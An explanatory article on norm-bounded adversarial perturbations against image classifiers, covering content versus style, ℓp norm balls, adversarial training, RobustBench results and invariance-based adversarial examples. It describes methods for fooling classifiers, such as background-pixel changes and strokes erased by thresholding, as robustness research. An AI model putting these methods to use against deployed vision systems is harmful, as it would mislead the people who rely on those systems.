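# Norm-Bounded Perturbations and Changes of Content or Style

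## Content, style and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The usual example starts with a photograph of a panda, which an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, labels "panda". The attacker then makes a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, and the model gives a different answer. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), this error is interesting because a person may be unable to tell the two pictures apart, and it would be trivial if the altered picture no longer looked like the original.

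Research on norm-bounded perturbations usually counts a change to a picture as small if the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original stays within a set limit. This limit does not account for what the picture shows, which determines its class. Erasing one bar of a letter can turn it into a different letter even though few pixels change, whereas brightening the whole picture changes every pixel but leaves the letter the same.

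### The true class and the allowed changes

To call an answer wrong, we need a source of right answers, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call the oracle in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The oracle is a function O that gives every possible input its true class, or a "garbage" value ⊥ if the input shows nothing that anyone could label. In practice the oracle is a panel of people. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a new label for an altered picture when at least 70 per cent of their evaluators agreed on it. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker has made so that the model f and the oracle give different outputs, f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

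That definition is hard to apply because someone has to look at every candidate. Researchers therefore start from an input x whose class y they already know, allow the attacker only small changes, and assume that none of these changes alters the class. Any change in the model's answer then counts as an error, so nobody has to consult the panel again. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of a medical-imaging model, explicitly requires that the perturbation leave the input's perceptual and semantic content unchanged, and a limit on size is only a proxy for that requirement.

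The set of changes an attacker may make is the threat model. A full description of an attacker covers more than this: NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. For adversarial examples the capabilities matter most, and the usual way to pin them down is a norm, a measure of the length of a list of numbers. An image with n pixels is such a list, and so is the perturbation δ = x′ − x that turns one image into another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the formula for the ℓp norm:

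‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Three versions of the ℓp norm are widely used. ℓ2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ∞ is the limit of the ℓp formula as p grows, and it equals the largest change to any single pixel. ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much, and is not strictly a norm.

The norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. People have to choose ε, the attacker's budget. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of attacks on printed ballots, six US election security experts looked at samples and voted on which noise levels nobody would notice. They chose 16/255 for ℓ∞ and 2 for ℓ2. For ordinary images, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *Vision-Language Model Confidence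 Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares perturbations of that size with harmless edits using LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations. The perturbations had a mean LPIPS distance of 0.067, slightly below the 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing. A person who looks closely can see the perturbation on a minority of images.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance between two images. LPIPS approximates this distance, and the norm ball is a cruder approximation. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) calls the norm ball a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", but defends it as explicit and reproducible.

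Adversarial training uses the ball to make a model more stable. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a loss, a number that grows with the model's error on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point of the ball around each example:

min over θ of the average over i of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

To find a harmful δ, the computer repeatedly moves the pixels a short step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the result back into the ball if it has left. Then it adjusts θ to lower the loss at the resulting point. The formula uses yᵢ, the class of the unaltered input, as the label for every point in the ball. If the ball contains a picture of something else, the procedure therefore trains the model to give the wrong answer for that picture.

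Robust accuracy, the usual score for such a model, also treats the original label as the correct answer. It is the share of test inputs to which the model still gives that label under every attack tried. Zhao warns that a failed attack proves little, because a better search might have succeeded. Some methods therefore supply a certificate, a mathematical proof that no point in the ball changes the model's answer. The proof does not show whether the original label is still right for every point in the ball.

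### An image as the product of content and style

To say what a norm leaves out, one needs a description of how images come about. A structural causal model is such a description: a set of equations, each stating how one variable arises from its causes. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, use one with two blocks of hidden variables, content c and style s. With g for the function that renders the picture, it reads:

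c = f_c(u_c)

s = f_s(c, u_s)

x = g(c, s)

The terms u_c and u_s are independent outside influences that account for everything the equations do not explain. In a classification task, content consists of the factors that determine the true class, while style consists of the other factors that shape the picture, such as lighting, position or texture. Content may influence style. For instance, in the artificial images that von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered, hares tend to take on the colour of their surroundings, as some real hares do. Style does not influence content, since changing a hare's colour does not change its class.

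An intervention on s sets the style to a chosen value, or replaces the equation that produces it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we keep the content and outside influences of a picture x = g(c, s) fixed and replace s with a new style s̃, we get x̃ = g(c, s̃), the picture the same object would have produced under other conditions. However far apart x and x̃ are in pixels, they have the same true class, because c has not changed. But if a photographer overexposes a picture until every pixel is white, the oracle can no longer name a class, even though only the lighting has changed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that g is invertible, so that the content can always be recovered from the picture.

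Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, make much the same distinction and call the two sides core and style. In one of their experiments, a network has to tell whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. The glasses are content and the brightness of the image is style. In the training pictures, the people with glasses appear in brighter images, as they might if many of them were outdoors in sunglasses. A standard network learned to rely on brightness, and it did badly once the researchers reversed the association. What counts as content can depend on the task, though. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant or whether a coloured elephant still counts as one, and they say the answer depends on the circumstances.

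They also measure the size of a change by how far the style features shift, scaled by how much those features vary in the training data. This distance doesn't use pixels, whereas a norm ball is defined only on the pixels of the finished image, without reference to c or s.

### Three changes to one picture

For example, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, might show a bright letter E at 0.95 on a dark background at 0.05. The letter covers 500 pixels. Its bottom bar is 25 pixels long and 4 thick, so it contains 100 pixels, each 0.9 brighter than the background.

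An attacker could add 0.03 to some pixels and subtract 0.03 from the others, in a pattern that covers the whole picture but depicts nothing. This change has an ℓ2 size of √(10,000 × 0.03²) = 3, and the letter is still an E. If the attacker instead paints over the bottom bar in the background colour, the ℓ2 size is √(100 × 0.9²) = 9, and the E becomes an F. Turning up the light so that every pixel brightens by 0.2 gives an ℓ2 size of √(10,000 × 0.2²) = 20, or about 19.5 because the letter's own pixels are capped at 1. The letter is still an E after this change.

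| Change | Effect | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of ±0.03 on every pixel | No meaning, still an E | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Erasing the bar, contrast 0.9 | Content: E becomes F | 100 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Brightening every pixel by 0.2 | Style: still an E | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Erasing the bar, contrast 0.1 | Content: E becomes F | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

Zhao's first-order calculation shows how a pattern without meaning can affect a model. A perturbation changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel. With a ceiling of ε per pixel, the attacker does best to change every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose ε = 0.03 and the slope has size 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels. The attacker's pattern then raises the loss by 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 3. If the signs are random instead,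 most of the terms cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.03, a hundredth as much.

Under ℓ2, making the model robust to the brightening requires a ball of radius about 20. The erasure that turns the E into an F lies less than half that distance away, and the ball is large enough to include painting over 493 of the letter's 500 pixels. Adversarial training on this ball could therefore train the model on an F labeled E. A radius just under 9 excludes this particular F but covers brightening only up to 0.09. This happens because brightness is a single number in s, but the renderer g copies it into 10,000 pixels and the norm adds up all the copies.

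The same is true of photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The change had an ℓ2 size of 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took a change of size 22. In both cases, random noise of the same size was imperceptible. The researchers expect this in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

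ℓ∞ puts the three changes in another order: 0.03 for the pattern, 0.2 for the brightening, 0.9 for the erasure. A ball of radius 0.2 now takes in the brightening and keeps out the F, which is what one would want. Even an attacker who spends the whole budget on dimming the bar and lightening the ground around it leaves a contrast of 0.5, easily enough to read.

This success depends on the letter contrasting strongly with its background. If the same E is drawn at 0.5 on a background of 0.4, erasing the bar changes the image by 0.1 in ℓ∞, compared with 0.2 for the brightening, so the F is back inside the ball. An attacker can reduce the change to 0.05 by darkening the bar and brightening every other pixel by that amount. In ℓ2, erasing the faint bar is a change of size 1, smaller than the meaningless pattern.

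High contrast does not always help either. Sliding the original bold E four pixels to the right changes 400 pixels by 0.9. This change has an ℓ2 size of 18 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.9, the same ℓ∞ size as erasing the bar. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slight rotations and translations produce large ℓp distances though people hardly notice them, while removing a few important edges produces a small distance but a change people do notice. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

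### Which changes the ball gets wrong

Whether a given ball is safe depends on how far the nearest picture of another class lies from its centre. Tramèr and colleagues define this class-change distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

For the bold E, ε*(x) is at most 9 in ℓ2, since erasing the bar is enough to change the class, and it may be lower if people read an F once the bar has partly faded. As long as ε is below ε*(x), every picture in the ball that the oracle can label belongs to the class of x. Above that value, the shortcut fails because the ball also contains pictures of another class. A change can be small (inside the ball) or large (outside it), and it can affect content or only style, which gives four cases.

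The norm ball works well for small changes of style. If the E is brightened by 0.02, the ball requires the model to keep its answer, which is correct because the true class has not changed. If the model changes its answer, the brightened image is a sensitivity-based adversarial example, a perturbed input that changes the model's answer but not the true class. The ±0.03 pattern produces the same kind of error, although it is debatable whether such a pattern is a change of style.

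A large change of content, such as erasing the E and drawing an O, lies outside the ball. The robustness requirement doesn't apply there, so it never requires a wrong answer, but it also doesn't test whether the model's label changes with the letter. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a model's label unchanged, and treats as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to these.

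The norm ball wrongly treats a small change of content as one that preserves the class. Once ε reaches ε*(x), the ball contains the F, and a model must still classify it as E to count as robust. If the model does, the F is an invariance-based adversarial example, an input whose true class has changed although the model's output has not. This error comes from excessive invariance, a failure to respond to changes that matter, but robust accuracy counts it as a success.

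The norm ball also wrongly leaves out large changes of style. A model should still read an E after the brightness rises by 0.2, but training and testing with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 don't include a change that large. A model could therefore have perfect robust accuracy and still fail on every photograph from a brighter room.

A smaller norm ball excludes more changes of content but also misses more changes of style, and a larger ball does the opposite. A single radius can include every change of style that matters and exclude every change of content only if all those changes of style are smaller in the norm than the smallest change of content. Distance-oracle misalignment, where some input of another class lies as near as one of the same class, rules this out.

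## The case for the norm ball as a minimum requirement

Researchers who use norm balls know that the ball leaves out many changes of lighting and position. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) framed adversarial training as the min-max problem given above. They worked with ℓ∞ balls and left more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research. They called robustness to a well-defined class of attackers an "important stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. The claim is only that a good model has to pass this test, whatever other tests it also has to pass.

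### A test with fixed rules

Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks, and their designers could not tell whether a stronger attack would break them. Mądry and colleagues first fixed the set of allowed perturbations and then trained the model against it. If the loss is low at the worst point of that set, it is low everywhere else in the set, so no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This requires a set that a computer can search, which rules out "every change that a person would overlook". An ℓ∞ ball is suitable because the computer can stay inside it just by capping the change to each pixel.

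The search may still miss the worst point. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random places in the ball around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on the slope of the loss would not find points with much higher loss. Certificates don't depend on this conjecture, but they also need a precisely specified set.

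A precise set also makes claims of robustness refutable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, when other researchers were quickly breaking most new ones. They argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker without limits can simply change what the picture shows. Critics must also stay within the stated limits to refute a claim. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack of size 1.4 refutes the claim. An attack that is small in ℓ∞ but larger than 1.5 in ℓ2 doesn't refute it, though the attack may be worth knowing about.

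RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of robust models that applies the same rules to every model. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The maintainers test every model themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the pictures that the previous attacks did not cause the model to misclassify. They exclude some kinds of model that tend to make the attacks fail without being more robust, such as those whose loss has zero slope with respect to the pixels, which gives a slope-following attack no direction to follow.

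Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but they argue that a model without ℓp robustness will almost certainly lack robustness in more realistic settings too. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient. If a realistic attacker may make any change that preserves the true class, those changes include imperceptible ones, so a model that fails on imperceptible noise also fails against this attacker. A model that misclassifies the bold E under the ±0.03 pattern has a fault, even if it handles bright light well.

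The argument works only if ε stays below the class-change distance ε*(x). Croce and colleagues say that researchers choose ε so that the true label "should stay the same". If every picture has the same radius, ε has to be smaller than the smallest ε*(x) in the dataset.

### How far apart the classes lie

One might check this by measuring the distance between pictures of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did so for four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (pictures from a subset of the ImageNet classes). For every training picture and every test picture, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset, separately for training and test pictures.

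| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training examples, two of which are the same picture under different labels and one of which is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures. Some of the budgets are low. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model to withstand 0.3, and RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, about three times the 0.005 in the table. Even at these larger budgets, the smallest distance is more than 2ε.

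The factor of two matters because balls of radius ε around two pictures can overlap only if the pictures are at most 2ε apart. If the ball around a dog overlapped the ball around a cat, no classifier could give the right label throughout both. Earlier researchers had suspected that something like this made a conflict between accuracy and robustness inevitable. Yang and colleagues prove that it is not inevitable when the classes are far enough apart. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they construct a classifier g that picks the class whose nearest member is closest:

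g(x) = the class i with the smallest dist(x, Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the set of all examples of class i. An example of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. If it moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so g's output does not change. The classifier therefore labels every example correctly and is robust at any radius below r. For the CIFAR-10 training pictures, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation radius.

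The researchers conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust models comes from current training methods. Adversarial training and two related methods performed much better on the training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for the two related methods. A later paper, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), also finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

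Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorem, which covers every picture the data source could produce, and their measurements, which cover only the pictures in the datasets. They reply that dogs that look like cats may exist but are too rare to turn up in the test sets. This is a reasonable answer if the worry is photographs that somebody might happen to take.

An attacker, however, can build a picture that no camera would produce. The class-change distance ε*(x) is defined over all possible pictures, including these. If the nearest picture of another class in a dataset is 0.212 away, then ε*(x) is at most 0.212 and may be far smaller. The measurement gives an upper limit on ε*(x), but the minimum-requirement argument needs a lower limit.

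The faint letter from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a dataset contains a faint E, drawn at 0.5 on a background of 0.4, while every F in it is bold, at 0.95 on 0.05. The nearest F is at least 0.35 away from the faint E, because the backgrounds alone differ by that much. If no pair of different letters is closer than this, the dataset is r-separated for r = 0.175, and by the theorem, some classifier is right on every letter in it and robust at a radius of 0.15. But an attacker can turn the faint E into an F by erasing its bottom bar, which changes the image by only 0.1. The classifier still calls it an E, because the faint E is the closest example, and this counts as correct in the robustness score.

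Yang and colleagues' result still counts against the claim that the two scores must conflict on these datasets, because accuracy on the original pictures and constancy inside the ball can both be perfect. Distances between dataset pictures can't show whether constancy inside the ball is always the right behaviour, since that depends on what people see there.

### Whether real attackers stay inside the ball

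Another objection is that the norm ball doesn't describe any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that people cannot distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate cropping or a wide border. A spammer creates the whole image, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

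They also describe the test set attack, in which an attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary picture that the model gets wrong. A defence that raises the error rate on unaltered pictures makes this attack easier, so on this view the defence may leave the system less secure.

In a small experiment in the paper, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, altering only background pixels a short distance away from the strokes of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the model's accuracy was zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, with a median of six tries before the model made an error. A larger norm ball would not help, because the background changes are so large in every ℓp norm that a ball big enough to include them would also contain pictures of other digits.

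Carlini and colleagues cite this paper in their reply and accept that the threat model is unrealistic, but they argue in part that security is only one reason to study worst cases. A system that fails once in a billion inputs looks perfect in ordinary testing, since a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. A deliberate search that finds no failures is much better evidence of reliability. They also regard the gap between how well people and models handle slightly altered pictures as a measure of progress, whether or not anyone would exploit it.

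The two camps are close on this point. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting small-norm research as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, added notes to the earlier one defending it as basic research that may later bear on security. He disagrees about the test set attack, however, arguing that an attacker cares less about how common errors are than about whether they are easy to find and repeat, so the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

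Gilmer and colleagues disagree more sharply with the maintainers of RobustBench about whether progress inside the ball carries over to anything else. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-ball score meant it as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would generalise. The best solutions were models trained directly on the score, and these did not seem to generalise to other threat models. The RobustBench maintainers are more optimistic. In their FAQ, they list studies that found uses for ℓp robustness in transfer learning, in interpretability and against perturbations unseen in training, and they say they plan to add other perturbation sets.

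The minimum-requirement argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, because its only inference is that a model that fails inside the ball will also fail outside it. That inference is strongest for an attacker who controls the pixels directly. It is weaker for a pirate who films a television screen, because he cannot set each pixel to a computed value, so a model that fails inside the ball may still detect his copy.

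### The benchmark in 2026

Norm balls remain a common reference point for robustness research. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with all 186 robust models from RobustBench, across three ℓ∞ tests and one ℓ2 test. For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, it counts 98 models, none newer than 2024. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, also uses this budget and covers natural shifts in the data in a separate part.

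In July 2026, Bunzel reported that the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test was 75.28 per cent, achieved by MeanSparse, which classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent in 2017, measured with their own attacks, and the leading entry in 2021 reached 66.56 per cent. After nine years of work, the best model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures in a test that its defenders call a minimum requirement.

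Accuracy has not caught up either, although Yang and colleagues showed that it could in principle. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so the test set attack would succeed on 0.5 per cent of pictures against it, compared with 6.4 per cent against MeanSparse. Part of this difference comes from the choice of network. The robust models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate when Bunzel matched each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

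More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap in robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures, and their best model reached about 74 per cent robust accuracy. Extrapolating from these models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent regardless of the computation used in training. They expect people to reach about the same limit, because in their small human study about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fitted the original label.

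## The case that norm balls trade sensitivity for invariance

A model is excessively invariant if it keeps a picture's original label after an attack has made that label wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) began research on this error in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, where they allowed changes of any size and asked how much of a picture they could replace without changing a classifier's output. Later papers by overlapping teams limited the changes to a norm ball and made a stronger claim, that training a model to ignore small changes can make it ignore changes that matter.

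### Keeping the logits and replacing the rest

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Most networks lose information before that layer, so the logits don't determine a unique picture. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network F that loses no information. It turns a picture x of d numbers into a list of d numbers, z = F(x), and each list corresponds to exactly one picture. The first C numbers, one per class, are the logits z_s. The rest, z_n, don't affect which class is picked. The network misclassified 29.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation pictures, about as many as two widely used networks, VGG19 (28.7) and ResNet-18 (30.4).

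Because F is invertible, one can join the logits of picture A to the remaining numbers of picture B and compute the picture that belongs to the combination:

x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The new pictures looked like B, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave A. On MNIST, the researchers could also pair any digit with any set of logits. To check that the invertible design was not the cause, they tested an ordinary network, ResNet-152, and found the same fault. They could adjust the pixels of one picture until its logits nearly matched those of another.

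Combining A's logits with B's other numbers may give a set of values that no natural picture would produce. The new pictures are fair samples of the data only if z_s and z_n are statistically independent, which the researchers did not expect of an ordinary network. They report that the ImageNet pictures still looked close to natural photographs.

They trace the fault to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces one's uncertainty about the class y. Since F loses nothing, the class information in a picture splits exactly into two parts:

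I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Training with cross-entropy increases the information the logits carry about the label, I(y; z_s). If one easy clue, such as a background texture, already predicts the label on the training data, the loss does not push the network to use the object's shape as well. The shape can stay in z_n, where someone can alter it without changing the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on z_n alone, and it predicted the label better than the network's own logits did.

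As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the class from z_n, and train the network to make that classifier fail while keeping its own logits accurate. They prove that if z_n then carries no class information, the logits keep all of it even after an adversarial shift in the data. The proof assumes that the shift adds no class information to z_n and that no features are informative only in combination. When they swapped z_n between digits in a network trained this way, only the style of the digit changed.

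They also added misleading clues to two versions of MNIST. In one, the position of a single added pixel indicated the class of each training digit, and in the other, each class had its own background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. With cross-entropy, the invertible network made almost no errors in training, but its test error was 57.1 per cent without the pixel and 73.7 per cent with shuffled textures. The new loss reduced these figures to 34.7 and 60.0 per cent. The improvement supports their diagnosis, but a network that misclassifies a third of digits without the pixel still relies heavily on it.

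Nobody had trained these networks to resist small perturbations, so excessive invariance can arise without norm balls. To blame the norm ball, one has to show that it makes the invariance worse.

### From any change to a bounded change

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts with the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture. The classifier is perfectly stable because no perturbation can change its answer, but it also misses every change of class. Stability is therefore worth little unless one also checks that the model's answer changes when the class does.

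A more practical example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This makes it very robust in ℓ∞, because thresholding removes most perturbations. But an attacker can draw a new stroke at a brightness of 0.49 on a black background, and the classifier will delete it before classifying the digit. In one demonstration, a 1 and a 4 that people easily tell apart become identical after this step.

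They also show that one classifier can have both faults. Its task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A correct classifier would measure a point's distance from the centre using all 500 coordinates, but theirs uses only 490. It is nearly perfect on random points, because the ten missing coordinates rarely contribute much to that distance.

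Suppose a point lies on the inner sphere and its ten ignored coordinates are all zero. Adding √(1.3² − 1²) ≈ 0.83 to one of them moves the point to the outer sphere, which changes its true class, but the classifier still computes a distance of 1 and outputs "inner". An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, which preserves its true class, making the ignored coordinates larger and the others smaller until the computed distance is short enough that the output changes to "inner". The first attack works only from the inner sphere and the second only from the outer one, so someone who ran just one of them would conclude that half of the points were safe.

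Tramèr and colleagues defined both kinds of error for changes inside the norm ball, starting from pictures that the model classifies correctly. Their definition of a sensitivity-based adversarial example only assumes that the true class stays the same, while their definition of an invariance-based one requires the oracle's label to change.

The size bound keeps the invariance definition from being trivial. Without it, an attacker could take any ordinary 3 that the model misclassifies as an 8 and present it as an altered version of a real 8. The 2018 study avoided this problem by instead requiring all the logits to match, not just the final answer.

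Tramèr and colleagues note that other researchers found it hard to make pictures from different classes produce matching logits in a robust model, though this is easy in an ordinary one. So robust training seems to reduce the fault that the 2018 study found in the logits. But the criticism of norm balls concerns the model's final answer, which can stay the same across the ball even if the logits change.

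### The dilemma at a single picture

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if it always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Formally, for every x, every x₁ of the same class as x and every x₂ that is not of that class,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A distance is misaligned if it places any picture closer to one of a different class than to another of its own class. Every norm is misaligned in any realistic task. If somebody gradually fades the bottom bar of a bold E, people stop reading it as an E at some point. The pictures just before and just after that point are almost identical but belong to different classes, while the picture just before it is far from an E drawn in the opposite corner. Misalignment alone is therefore a weak objection. It becomes serious when the distant pictures of the same class show changes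 that a model ought to handle.

The problem with the bold E arises wherever a picture of the same class lies further away than the class-change distance ε*(x). A norm ball that includes the brightened E, at an ℓ2 distance of 19.5, also includes the F, at 9. Any radius between 9 and 19.5 has both drawbacks, because the ball includes the F but excludes the brightened E.

A robust model is certain to make an error when the radius is above ε*(x), but below it an error is only possible, because the model might read the brightened E correctly for other reasons. A classifier can still avoid errors at the larger radii, but only by failing the norm-ball objective. For example, the oracle, used as a classifier, reads all three letters correctly but counts as non-robust at a radius of 20 because its answer changes from E to F.

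The dilemma is compatible with treating the ball as a minimum requirement, accepting a radius below ε*(x), and testing brightness separately. But it rules out reaching general robustness by enlarging the ball, because robustness on the larger ball requires errors before the ball is large enough to include the harmless changes.

### Why a better distance doesn't come first

Another option is to train on balls of a distance that is aligned with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

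Suppose we have an aligned distance for handwritten digits and store ten pictures, one of each digit. If a new picture x is a 7, the stored 7 has the same class as x and the other nine do not, so by the definition of alignment the stored 7 is the nearest to x. We can therefore correctly classify every digit that people can read by giving it the class of the nearest stored picture, using ten examples and no training.

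Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier f can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if f gives them the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because f is always right, so pictures of the same class are always closer than pictures of different classes. But it is useless for building a classifier, because computing it already requires one.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment over every possible picture. A distance can still be better than ℓp norms without being perfect, as LPIPS is meant to be. One can also know that tilting a digit by a few degrees is harmless without being able to read every digit. But the lemma undermines the plan of finding the correct distance first and then deriving the correct classifier from it, since anyone who had the correct distance would already have the correct classifier.

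### A feature that is too robust

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a robust model can misread pictures inside the ball without losing ordinary accuracy, so its developers may get no warning. A model can fit its training data and still give the same label throughout a ball that contains pictures of other classes, if the data leave those pictures out, as with the faint E from the previous section. MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits that are almost purely black and white. Even an unlimited supply of such digits might not include the in-between pictures on which an overly robust model fails.

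Fitting the training data is not enough, however, because overly robust models also do well on new test pictures. The data must therefore contain overly robust features, which predict the label and survive perturbations large enough to change the true class. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features that matter here are:

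x₁ = z/2

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise

The oracle's class is the sign of x₁. In the real world k is large, and when k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5 per cent of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to remove unusual examples, which the model represents by reducing k to 1 + α for some small α. When α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99 per cent of the time. Labels are also wrong with a small probability δ, such as 0.01.

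One classifier uses only x₁ and another uses only x₂. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each feature by up to its budget of 0.99. If x₂ = 1, the attacker can reduce it only to 0.01, which is still positive, so the classifier that uses x₂ does not change its answer. If x₁ = 0.5, the attacker can reduce it to −0.49, and the oracle then assigns the other class because the sign of x₁ defines the class. The table gives the results for α = 0.02 and δ = 0.01.

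| | Classifier using x₁ | Classifier using x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Agreement with the oracle under the worst change at ε = 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

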